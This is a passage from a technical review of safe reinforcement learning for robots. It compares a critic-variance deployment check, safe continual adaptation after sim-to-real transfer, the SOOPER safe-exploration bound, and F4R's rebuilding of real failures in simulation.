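Danesh and colleagues tested this on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, with ten recorded real runs. When training varied the body's mass by up to ±1 kg, the variance was too high and the check blocked deployment. After they widened the range to ±3 kg and trained further, the recordings passed. They widened the friction range in the same way. The robot then walked on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo for 60 seconds at a time while carrying 3 kg, without failing in any trial.

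These trials show that the approved policy worked, but not that the veto was necessary, because nobody ran the rejected policy on the robot. The evidence for the veto comes from simulations of a four-legged robot, where policies with higher critic variance earned much lower rewards. The limit also changes each time the training range grows, so recordings can pass partly because the limit has risen.

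UARL's critics estimate reward instead of failure, but a developer could apply the same check to a group of safety critics. High variance would be a good reason to delay deployment, but low variance would be weaker evidence of safety because the critics could share the same error. For example, critics trained on ManiGuard's clutter runs might all wrongly predict that nothing will fall over.

### Continuing to learn on the robot

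A robot's motors wear and its surroundings change, so a developer may want it to keep learning after deployment. Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a safety critic to guard these updates. They first train a policy and a critic in randomised simulation. The critic estimates a safety cost, such as the cost of reaching a joint limit. On the real robot, the estimated cost determines each update to the policy:

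- If the cost is above the safety limit, the update only reduces the cost.
- If the cost is well below the limit, the update only improves the task reward.
- Near the limit, the update combines both aims and removes the parts that conflict.

The real data cover only a few situations, so the policy could forget what it learned in simulation. To prevent this, Josifovski and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

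$$L=L_{\text{update}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\tilde\theta_i)^2.$$

Here θ̃ᵢ is the value of network weight *i* after simulated training, θᵢ is its current value, and *Fᵢ* measures how strongly that weight affected the policy's actions in simulation. Weights with a large *Fᵢ* therefore change little, while the others can adapt to the real robot.

The test used a KUKA arm that had to reach four targets in turn without passing its joint limits. Each training run used 400 short real attempts. A policy trained without the safety cost learned to move faster, overshot the targets and hit the joint limits. Adding the cost kept the robot within the safety limit on average. In a separate grasping task, success on the real arm rose from 20 to 60 percent after 100 real attempts. Those percentages come from five training runs and may represent as few as five test grasps each, in which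 case the arm went from one successful grasp to three.

This method uses the critic to guard the updates, not to check each action before the robot carries it out. The robot can still reach a joint limit while it learns, so the method is suitable only where such mistakes do no harm. The critic also keeps learning from real costs without the penalty that protects the policy, so it might forget dangers that don't occur in the new data. Josifovski and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't detect conditions outside the range it was trained on.

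### A bound on safety during learning

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do check each action. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious fallback policy, which can come from a simulator, and learns a model of the real robot from its experience. At step *t*, the robot carries out the new policy's action only if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k c_k+\gamma^t\,Q_{\text{pess}}(s_t,a_t)<d.$$

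The sum is the safety cost so far, discounted by γ per step, and *d* is the safety budget. $Q_{\text{pess}}$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes the action and the fallback then takes over. If the budget is 5 and the robot has used 2, it may take an action with an estimated discounted future cost of 2.5, but if the estimate is 3.2, the fallback takes over instead.

The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty at every step for the model's uncertainty. *SPiDR* penalises disagreement between simulators in a similar way, but SOOPER's uncertainty shrinks as the robot collects real data. The new policy trains in the learned model, where each run ends as soon as the fallback would take over. The policy then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the fallback would have earned, so it learns to avoid triggering the fallback when it can safely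 earn more.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including early in learning. This guarantee is stronger than one that covers only the finished policy. However, it limits only the average total cost, so individual runs can still fail.

The proof has demanding assumptions. The fallback must be safe for every possible robot within a known distance of the simulator, and the learned model's uncertainty must cover its real errors. The proof also sets the strength of the penalty at

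$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar C$ is at least the highest cost per step, $d_S$ is the number of state variables, β scales the model's uncertainty to cover its errors, and σ is the size of the random noise. With $\bar C$ = 1, γ = 0.99, $d_S$ = 4, β = 2 and σ = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of just 0.001 would then add almost 6 to the estimated cost of a single step, more than the whole budget in the example above. A developer would probably need a much smaller penalty to let the robot explore at all, and the proof would no longer apply.

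Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on real hardware and report that the results support the theory. For a robot arm working among glasses, the hardest condition to meet would be knowing the distance between simulator and reality. If real tableware topples in ways the simulator never reproduces, an estimate of that distance based on other situations will be too small.

### Rebuilding real failures in simulation

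When a real failure does occur, the developer can use it to improve the simulated training data. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *F4R*, do this to improve a robot's policy:

1. A vision-language model watches the recording of a failed run and identifies when it went wrong and which features of the scene contributed.
2. The system rebuilds the scene in a simulator, using a smartphone scan of the workspace and images of the objects from the robot's wrist camera.
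3. It varies the features related to the failure around their recovered values and keeps the rest fixed. If a turned drawer caused the failure, for example, it varies the drawer's angle.
4. The policy trains on successful simulated runs in these scenes together with the original real demonstrations, then improves further by trial and error in the simulator.
5. The robot returns to work, and any new failures start another round.

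They tested the result on a real UR5 arm with four tasks, using 20 trials of each under conditions that had caused failures.

| Training after the failures | Successes in 80 trials |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| One hour of new real demonstrations | 57 |
| Simulation with broad randomisation | 62 |
| F4R | 72 |

The comparison with broad randomisation is the most useful for safety critics, because both versions used the same policy design and amount of simulated experience. Concentrating the variation around observed failures gave ten more successes than broad randomisation. Repeated rounds also helped. In a bowl-stacking task, success rose from 30 to 80 percent after the first round, then to 90 and 95 percent after later rounds.

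The diagnosis was right on the first attempt in 69 of 80 recordings. The recordings that were still misdiagnosed after a second attempt involved small shifts in camera position or changes in lighting. A wrong diagnosis could make the system vary the wrong feature, such as the lighting when the real cause was a slippery table.

Yu and colleagues also compared 24 versions of their policies in rebuilt and real scenes, and found a correlation of 0.76 between simulated and real success rates. This supports using the rebuilt scenes to train a policy for its task, but the scenes may not reproduce safety violations. In ManiGuard, the correlation between simulation and reality was even higher for success, but almost zero for violations.

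A developer could apply the same idea to a critic by rebuilding in simulation the table where a real glass fell, trying many actions from the moments before the fall, and adding the labelled results to the training data. Nobody has tested this with F4R. Before trying new actions, the developer should replay the robot's recorded movements in the simulated scene. If the simulated glass stays upright, the friction, weight or shape is probably wrong, and labels from that scene would teach the critic that the push that knocked over the real glass was safe.
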